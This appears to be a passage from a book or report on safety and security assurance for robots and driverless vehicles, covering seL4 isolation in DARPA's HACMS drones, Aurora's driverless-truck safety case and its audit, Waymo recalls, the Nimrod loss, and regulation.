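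Some made-up numbers show how much this simplifies a safety argument. Suppose a computer runs 20 programs, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If any one of them can endanger the flight, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

If the kernel isolates them and only two can affect the flight, the chance falls to $1-0.95^2\approx10\%$. The developers can then spend their time on those two.

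The safest assumption is that an attack on the Linux component will succeed. In October 2026, an OpenAI system found 948 separate flaws in the latest Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control, and demonstrated each with a working attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports a cost of about $1,280 per flaw. The system also wrote a patch for each one, but a robot remains vulnerable until its owner installs the patches.

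Isolation works only if the developers set it up correctly. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistake could connect the camera to the flight computer. The tool CAmkES therefore generates the configuration from a diagram of the components and produces a proof that the two match. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the last step, from these proofs to the security of the whole aircraft, was still an informal argument.

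### The hackers try again

HACMS had three phases of 18 months, and the hackers examined the new software after each:

| Software | What the hackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Documentation, code and six weeks | Serious weaknesses in all of them |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | The same | No break-in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the Linux component | No escape from that component and no effect on the flight |
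| Helicopter after phase 3 | Malicious software in the camera and on a maintenance device | Could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area |

The second phase was the hardest test of isolation, because the hackers started inside the aircraft's computer. In one trial they attacked the quadcopter during flight and destroyed its camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. When the helicopter flew with the new software, its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

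In February 2017, the helicopter flew a route near Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, with the malicious software on board. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit but didn't touch the controls. The attack damaged some subsystems without affecting the flight. Part of the protection came from a verified *geofence*, a small program that overrides other commands if the aircraft is about to leave a set area. It protects against bugs as well as attackers, much like the nuclear robot's safety controller.

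### How much the tests show

A failed attack is weaker evidence of security than it seems. The rule of three doesn't apply to hacking attempts, because they are not independent trials with a fixed chance of success. Hackers learn from each failure, and a single new idea could work against every aircraft of the same type. We therefore can't use six weeks without a break-in to calculate the probability that the next team will fail.

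Still, these tests were more demanding than most. The hackers had the source code and had already shown their skill on the original aircraft. In phase 2 they were also given a level of control that real attackers would first have to gain. They had a good chance of finding any badly configured isolation or any connection between components that the developers had missed. However, Fisher and colleagues managed the program, and Cofer's and Klein's teams built the software, so all three accounts come from people with a stake in its success. Cofer and colleagues quote the hackers' own final report, which calls the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack" and records no memory corruption or failure of isolation in the verified components assessed in the final phase.

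The tests also can't show how much of the improvement came from proof, because the researchers also added encryption, a safer language, new hardware and a new architecture. Encrypting the radio link alone would have stopped the easiest attack on the quadcopter. A fairer comparison would have the same hackers attack a third version, rebuilt just as carefully but on an unverified microkernel, which HACMS didn't have.

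The hackers assessed only the rebuilt parts, and much of the helicopter's software was not verified. Its flight computer ran a commercial operating system, VxWorks. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

In 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and challenged a much larger group of participants to steal it. Nobody succeeded, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*.

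### Where the proofs stop

The foundation, which maintains the kernel and its proofs, reports in *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This contrast is good evidence that the proofs work and shows where to look for remaining flaws.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main assumptions. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are assumed to be correct without proof. The hardware must behave as modelled. Devices that write directly to memory, as cameras and network cards often do, must not overwrite the kernel, so either their drivers must be verified or special hardware must restrict what the devices can reach.

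In July 2026, one of these assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a missing check that could let a program with sufficient permissions crash the entire computer. The flaw affected every earlier version on some 32-bit Arm processors, including configurations with a completed correctness proof, because the proof assumed that the affected operation was correct. Systems built with CAmkES don't give their components the permissions needed to trigger the flaw. The next release fixed more problems in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, several of them reported by Anthropic, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

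Two other limits concern robots in particular:

- **Processor cores:** The proofs cover only one core, while a computer that handles camera images usually has several. Work on a version for several cores is in progress.
- **Time:** A camera program that can't touch the flight software's memory could still delay it by using too much of the processor. A newer version of seL4 can limit each program's share. If a program may use 2 microseconds in every 10, for instance, it gets at most 20%. In 2026, researchers proved that version correct on RISC-V processors, but the proof for 64-bit Arm was still under way in July.

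One program may also learn secrets about another from how long an operation takes. The existing confidentiality proofs don't cover these timing leaks. Sison's *Verification and cross-domain communication update* describes continuing work on a proof that seL4 can prevent them.

### What isolation leaves exposed

Even a perfect kernel can't determine whether the person sending a command is the rightful operator. The HACMS team assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because a military operator might have a reason to destroy the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues concede that there is no simple defence against an attacker who takes over such a user's identity. Protecting the operator's keys and passwords is therefore a separate goal in the assurance case, and kernel proofs don't support it.

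False sensor signals cause a similar problem. If someone transmits a fake satellite navigation signal, the receiver and the software can work as designed while the aircraft flies to the wrong place. The geofence doesn't help if it relies on the same false position. The developers need another source to check the position against, such as a camera or motion sensors, just as a vehicle can use its own distance sensor to check messages from other vehicles.

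Isolation also can't protect a program from false data that it has to use. The helicopter's mission software checks the data it receives from the camera, but it can only catch data that look wrong. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that follows a person and drives faster the further away the person seems to be. If a malicious tracking program reports a false distance, the robot may accelerate into the person. Putting the tracker in its own component wouldn't prevent this, because the robot needs the tracker's reports, but a separate limit on speed near people could.

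### Robots on sale

Most robot developers don't have a verified kernel. They typically run ROS 2 on Linux. ROS 2 can encrypt messages and limit which programs may use which topics, but developers have to switch these protections on.

The threat model by Moulard and colleagues is a draft, last changed in January 2021, and they warn that dealing with every listed attack doesn't make a robot secure. They sort threats with STRIDE and rate each from 1 to 3 on five scales, such as damage and how easily attackers could discover it, for a total between 5 and 15. Because the ratings are added, an easy but less harmful attack can outrank a dangerous one. Altering a message between components scores 15 and listening to such messages scores 14. Running an attacker's code through a short-range radio link such as Bluetooth scores only 10, even though it has a higher damage rating than listening and threatens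 people's safety.

In September 2025, two security researchers published this kind of flaw in walking and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. A month earlier, another researcher had reported that weak access checks let outsiders redirect delivery and serving robots made by Pudu Robotics. Both problems concern who may give the robot orders, which HACMS had dealt with in its first phase.

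Turning on ROS 2's security features would not have fully solved the problem either. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Gelei Deng and colleagues modelled the system's communication and used a model checker to find four vulnerabilities in the security layer, which they confirmed on simulated and physical robots. An attacker could use these to steal confidential information or gain permissions that the developer had never granted. Formal verification was useful here for finding faults in a design already in wide use, even though the researchers did not try to prove the whole robot secure.

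### After HACMS

DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, which developed tools for building security requirements into a design from the start. Its current program, PROVERS, aims to help ordinary software engineers use formal verification and keep proofs up to date. PROVERS funds some of the work on seL4 and on LionsOS, an operating system that makes the kernel easier to use.

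seL4 is hard to use, which has been a major obstacle. Heiser compares it to assembly language because developers have to supply their own drivers, file systems and networking. Most of the successful products came from companies that worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates of their university. LionsOS provides drivers, file systems and networking as small, separate programs. One of its network drivers has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same chip. LionsOS's developers expect to finish verifying it in 2027.

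The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since the ONVO L60 in 2024. The kernel's proofs apply to a car only if the car uses a verified configuration, and the carmaker still has to show that the right functions are isolated from one another.

### What European law requires

Two European laws will make security a condition of selling a robot, though neither requires formal proof. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, replaces a 2006 directive. Under the new rules, connecting a machine to another device must not create a hazardous situation, and control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks to the extent that the risks require. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software, and the machine must keep a record of each safety software update for five years.

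The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that can connect to a network or another device, with exceptions that include products made exclusively for defence. A military helicopter would therefore be exempt, but a delivery robot would normally be covered. Its obligations arrive in stages:

| Date | What a manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Since 11 September 2026 | Report a vulnerability that attackers are actively using within 24 hours of learning of it, with further details within 72 hours |
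| From 11 December 2027 | Assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years |

The reporting duty also applies to robots that were already on the market. The ban on *known* vulnerabilities is harder to meet now that an AI system can find hundreds in a few days. A manufacturer whose robot runs Linux will have to fix many flaws over five years or more. Isolation doesn't remove that duty, but it makes a flaw in the camera software less likely to endanger anyone before the update arrives.

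## Driverless trucks: a safety case in commercial service

Most of the robots described so far were research projects, but Aurora Innovation, an American developer of driverless trucks, used a safety case to decide when to start commercial service. At the end of April 2025, it began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category on American roads. Aurora (2025) announced that it had started the service after closing its safety case. By then, the trucks had covered about 1,200 miles without a driver.

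### Five branches and 460 claims

The top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora has published only the top four levels of the framework behind its argument, in which five goals support this claim. In a presentation, Aurora (2024) gave the number of claims in each branch:

| Branch | Goal | Examples of what it covers | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
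| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | Merging, roadworks, pedestrians | 239 |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | Tyre blowouts, sensor failures | 45 |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every safety issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk | Tracking how often trucks brake hard | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Cyberattacks, behaviour after a crash | 79 |
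| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy | Staff training, reporting of safety concerns | 40 |

The number of claims depends on how the company uses the truck. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 for test drives with an operator at the wheel, almost 500 for driverless operation, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run.

The third goal covers only issues that somebody has identified. A truck that drives into floods could meet it if nobody at the company had thought of floods. The first branch has to cover that danger, because a flooded road is neither a broken part nor misuse. The public wording also doesn't put a number on "acceptably safe", so an outsider can't calculate whether the trucks meet it.

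### Mostly tests and procedures

*Safety Case Framework development and tailoring*, Aurora's explanation of its method, divides the evidence into two forms. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results, such as a report on emergency braking. Process evidence, such as an audit confirming that the testers followed the company's procedure, shows that people produced those results carefully and independently.

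Aurora does most of its testing in simulation, according to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). Engineers turn events from the road into simulations and vary them, and they build rarer scenarios from a federal classification of crashes. On closed tracks, they collect data on people lying in the road, because trucks encounter this too rarely in traffic to provide enough data.

One set of simulations re-created fatal collisions involving human-driven Class 8 trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and the company concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. This is good evidence about mistakes that human drivers make, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make, because those don't appear in a record of human crashes.

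To look for other dangers, Aurora's engineers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the truck can handle them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A broken-down car on the shoulder | An icy road, so the trucks stay off it |
| **Unknown** | A helicopter landing on the motorway, which the truck could probably avoid | An oversized load, such as a wind turbine blade, that no engineer had considered |

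The examples in the bottom row are illustrations, because nobody can list situations that are still unknown. The engineers try to discover the unknown unsafe situations, then change the truck or restrict where it drives. They cannot count how many remain undiscovered.

None of the evidence in Aurora's safety report is a mathematical proof. The closest thing is the fixed rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, that engineers write into the planner as "invariants". Within these rules, the planner learns from expert drivers. Aurora doesn't say whether anyone has proved that the planner always obeys them, as the indoor rover's team did for the invariants in its planner model. Such a proof would cover only the red lights that the truck detects. The company may have proofs about individual components in the unpublished levels of its safety case, but it hasn't said so.

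### How Aurora decides to launch

A claim closes when the truck passes the tests for the corresponding requirement. If it fails them, Aurora's Safety Review Board, made up of senior company leaders, discusses the risk, and the company then removes, reduces, or accepts it. A closed safety case can therefore include failed tests whose consequences the board considered tolerable.

The same board decides whether to launch. It reviews the safety case, test results, performance figures and operating procedures, and a driverless launch cannot go ahead until the safety case is complete. The release process also considers business and legal risks, and the people who can block a launch on safety grounds also run the company.

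Aurora told shareholders that the case was 97% closed at the end of October 2024. If every claim counts equally, about 14 of the 460 were still open. Its rival Kodiak put its driverless case at 93% in September 2026 and planned to launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Such percentages help track a project's progress, but they don't measure safety. The last few claims may well be the hardest, and a single false one can lead to a crash.

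Each new software release raises the question of safety again. In February 2026, Aurora announced its fourth release since the launch. Earlier releases had added night driving and the route to El Paso, and this one added driving in rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather had constrained driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. The company ran more than four million tests before clearing the release, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests failed and how much the tests differed.

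### What UL 4600 asks for

Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* names UL 4600 as one of the industry standards that use safety cases. UL, an American safety organisation, first published this standard for autonomous products in 2020. It differs greatly from the rules for a truck's mechanical parts. The federal air-brake standard, for example, requires a typical loaded tractor to stop from 60 miles an hour within 250 feet, which anyone can test by measuring the stopping distance on a track.

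Nobody can write an equally simple test for whether a driverless truck notices every hazard in time. UL 4600 therefore requires the developer to state safety claims, support them with arguments and evidence, and have an independent assessor review the result. It lists many topics and common mistakes that the developer must consider, such as sensor failures, unusual road users and maintenance errors. Some topics are compulsory, while the developer can omit others with a good reason. The standard sets no pass mark, number of test miles or acceptable crash rate, and doesn't require formal proof.

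The standard also expects the developer to keep testing the claims after launch, using safety performance indicators. Suppose a developer claims that its trucks miss at most 1 road closure in 10,000, and the fleet then misses 2 of the first 1,000. If the claim were true, the expected number of misses would be 0.1, and the probability of two or more would be about

$$1-e^{-0.1}(1+0.1)\approx0.5\%.$$

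The developer should treat the claim as false, then correct the truck, the claim or both. Aurora also tracks safety performance indicators. In its published example, an unusual rise in hard braking leads to an investigation.

One advantage of a list of tests is that a company can't argue away a failure. UL 4600 depends heavily on the assessor's skill and willingness to object.

### Edge Case's audit

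Aurora hired the engineering firm Edge Case in the first quarter of 2026 to assess its safety case. The audit took three months, and Edge Case announced the result on 25 June 2026. Aurora's driverless trucks had started service more than a year before the announcement, so the audit played no part in the original decision to launch. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, a trade-press account, wrongly places the launch in 2026.

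The auditors reviewed the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that they selected. They compared Aurora's work with federal guidance and with standards including UL 4600, and concluded that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". They also reported that factual evidence supported Aurora's safety claims. The announcement didn't give the size of the sample or list any weaknesses.

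Sample size matters a great deal. Suppose that 10 of the 460 claims have serious flaws and the auditors check 50 at random. The probability that they miss all 10 is

$$\frac{410}{460}\times\frac{409}{459}\times\cdots\times\frac{401}{451}\approx31\%.$$

If only one claim is flawed, they miss it 89% of the time. Experienced auditors would improve on these odds by picking claims that look doubtful, but they would still have to recognise the flaw.

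Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this and said that he doesn't select projects or influence reports. Still, Aurora was a paying customer run by one of Edge Case's own directors, and an auditor without this connection would be more convincing. Philip Koopman, one of Edge Case's founders, also led the drafting of UL 4600. That gives the firm relevant expertise, but it also means the audit didn't test whether the standard itself works.

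The timing of outside review could also be better. Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, requires a third party to endorse its safety case before it launches. Aurora commissioned an audit from the testing company TÜV SÜD in 2024, before its own launch, but the audit covered how Aurora manages safety rather than the whole safety case.

### Which claims the recalls disproved

A recall is one of the few public signs that part of a safety case was wrong. Waymo has recalled its robotaxis three times since TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme, an audit that Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025. Waymo hasn't published the full list of its claims, so the third column is a reconstruction:

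| Recall | What cars did | Claim the fault disproved |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Illegally passed stopped school buses | The car obeys the law around school buses |
| May 2026, 3,791 cars | Slowed down for water on faster roads but didn't always stop | The car stays out of water it can't cross |
| June 2026, nearly 3,900 cars | Drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones | The car recognises a closed road and keeps out |

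The two Waymo recalls involved different faults. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes the defect as a failure to stop after detecting the water. The perception claim might therefore still hold, but the claim about the planner's response does not. In the construction zones, the cars didn't recognise the closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports 13 such incidents.

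*Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (Geo News, 2026) reports that these closures were planned. Information about them existed before the cars arrived, so the fault may also have disproved a claim about keeping maps up to date.

The school bus problem also raises doubts about the repair. Federal accident investigators are examining an illegal pass in January 2026, the month after the recall. A developer who changes the software in response to a fault is making a new claim, that the change works, which also needs evidence.

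Waymo responded to the flood with weather restrictions, map changes and a same-day software update. After the construction-zone incidents, it first restricted freeway driving and then updated the software. Waymo hasn't said publicly which claims in its safety case it withdrew or rewrote, so outsiders can't tell whether it also looked for the same weakness elsewhere. For example, if the evidence that its cars recognise a closed road was inadequate, its evidence for closed bridges may be as well.

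A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation badly, so the recalls are consistent with Waymo's good overall record. But cars that run the same software also have the same software faults. Regulators estimated that 100% of the cars in the flood recall had the defect. Shared software also makes repairs fast, because one update can reach every car.

A safety case for supervised testing usually depends on the supervisor taking over in time. Crashes involving Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber and is under federal investigation, are evidence against assuming that. Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a human safety monitor on board. In some of the crashes, other drivers turned into the robotaxis, but only one report mentions that the monitor tried to intervene.

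### Half a million miles

Aurora's record is much shorter than Waymo's. It had driven just over 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025, and Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* gives its latest figure, from 8 October 2026, as more than 500,000. By the rule of three, half a million miles without a death would be compatible with a death rate hundreds of times that of human-driven trucks, so for now confidence in the trucks has to come mainly from the safety case.

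A truck described as "driverless" may still have a person on board. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that in October 2025 Aurora was still waiting for a new fleet that could run without a "partner-requested observer". An observer who never touches the controls doesn't change what the software does, but may make Aurora more willing to send the truck out.

Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and aims for more than 30,000 by 2030. A fault that occurs once a year across a fleet of 30 trucks could occur nearly three times a day across 30,000. A safety argument that was good enough for the first route may therefore need stronger evidence, even if the software stays the same.

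### The Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a crewed aircraft, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft's approved safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find such dangers.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that a careful one would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, without telling the Ministry of Defence how many there were. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

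Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. A driverless fleet's good record could produce the same attitude.

He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with more involvement from the people who operate the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

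### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 article on safety cases in certification that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. She thinks this confirmation bias affects honest and skilled engineers as well as careless ones. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

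Her objection has a simple mathematical side. Let $C$ be a claim and $E$ a piece of evidence. The evidence changes the odds that the claim is true by the factor

$$\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\neg C)}.$$

Suppose the claim is that a truck recognises road closures, and the evidence is that it avoids a set of simulated crashes. A truck with good sensors would probably pass whether or not it understands closure signs. If the chance of passing is 95% for a truck that recognises closures and 90% for one that doesn't, a pass multiplies the odds of the claim by only 1.06. For a track test with unfamiliar closures, the chances might be 95% and 5%, and a pass would multiply the odds by 19. A writer who looks only for support can fill thousands of pages with evidence like the simulated crashes, which may add very little to the case.

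In 2020, Robin Bloomfield of the consultancy Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter approach to assurance cases that uses measures like this. It also requires each step of the argument to be a valid deduction wherever possible, with any extra conditions written out. For Aurora's top claim, one such condition would be that the five branches cover every way a truck could be unacceptably dangerous.

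The writers also have to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. For the claim about closures, a defeater could be "the sign has fallen over" or "the closure began after the last map update". The writers record each one in the case, where reviewers can see it, and refute it with evidence, change the design, or openly accept the remaining risk.

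This answers much of Leveson's objection because it makes the search for faults part of the writers' job, but it doesn't remove the motive to stop searching early. A company with a launch date can record twenty weak defeaters, refute them all, and miss the one that matters. A reviewer whose pay and career don't depend on the launch has less reason to stop. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so independence isn't enough. The reviewer must also read the evidence and be able to delay the approval.

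### Whether reviewers find the flaws

Experiments could help settle the dispute, but few exist. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about whether assurance cases work. They identified seven benefits claimed by supporters and the evidence for and against each. Much of the support came from experience, which is hard to interpret because the companies using assurance cases also had skilled engineers, tests and regulators.

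There is better evidence that flawed arguments pass review. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments and found enough faulty reasoning to classify it by type. Reviewers can check for these types, but the classification doesn't show how many flaws a typical reviewer would catch.

Calculating confidence in an argument also requires judgement. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods and showed that they can give implausible results. They also noted that the inventors usually supported their methods with an example that worked rather than a controlled experiment. Leveson criticises writers of safety cases for the same habit.

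Until there are better experiments, it seems reasonable to use a safety case to organise evidence and expose assumptions, but to give its approval little weight as evidence of safety. The recalls support this, since all three followed a favourable audit of Waymo's programme.

### Which laws ask for a safety case

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles. Its safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the details to regulations, and the government's plans include a safety case from the company seeking authorisation. For trials, the government already asks for a safety case and a public version of it, in a code of practice that isn't law.

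A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to present a safety case, show that they manage safety properly, and keep monitoring their vehicles after they go on sale. Authorities would also test the vehicles, so the draft combines the kind of argument UL 4600 requires with checks that don't depend on the manufacturer's account.

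The United States has no general federal requirement for a safety case. The road safety agency, NHTSA, encourages developers to publish voluntary assessments covering 12 topics, and Aurora wrote its safety report as one of these. Once vehicles are on the road, developers must report certain crashes, and the agency can investigate defects and require recalls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would require a safety case. California's motor vehicle department has also proposed requiring one, as part of a plan to allow driverless heavy trucks.

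Federal rules require a truck driver who stops on the shoulder to put out warning triangles, which a truck without a driver can't do. In October 2026, regulators allowed flashing beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that an association of independent truckers and several safety groups opposed the exemption. One group, the Truck Safety Coalition, objected to the "scarcity of information" about the technology. Publishing more of the safety case would be one way to answer that complaint.

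Texas, where Aurora launched, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. A company must declare, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a safe stop if the system fails. The state doesn't require the argument and evidence behind that declaration.
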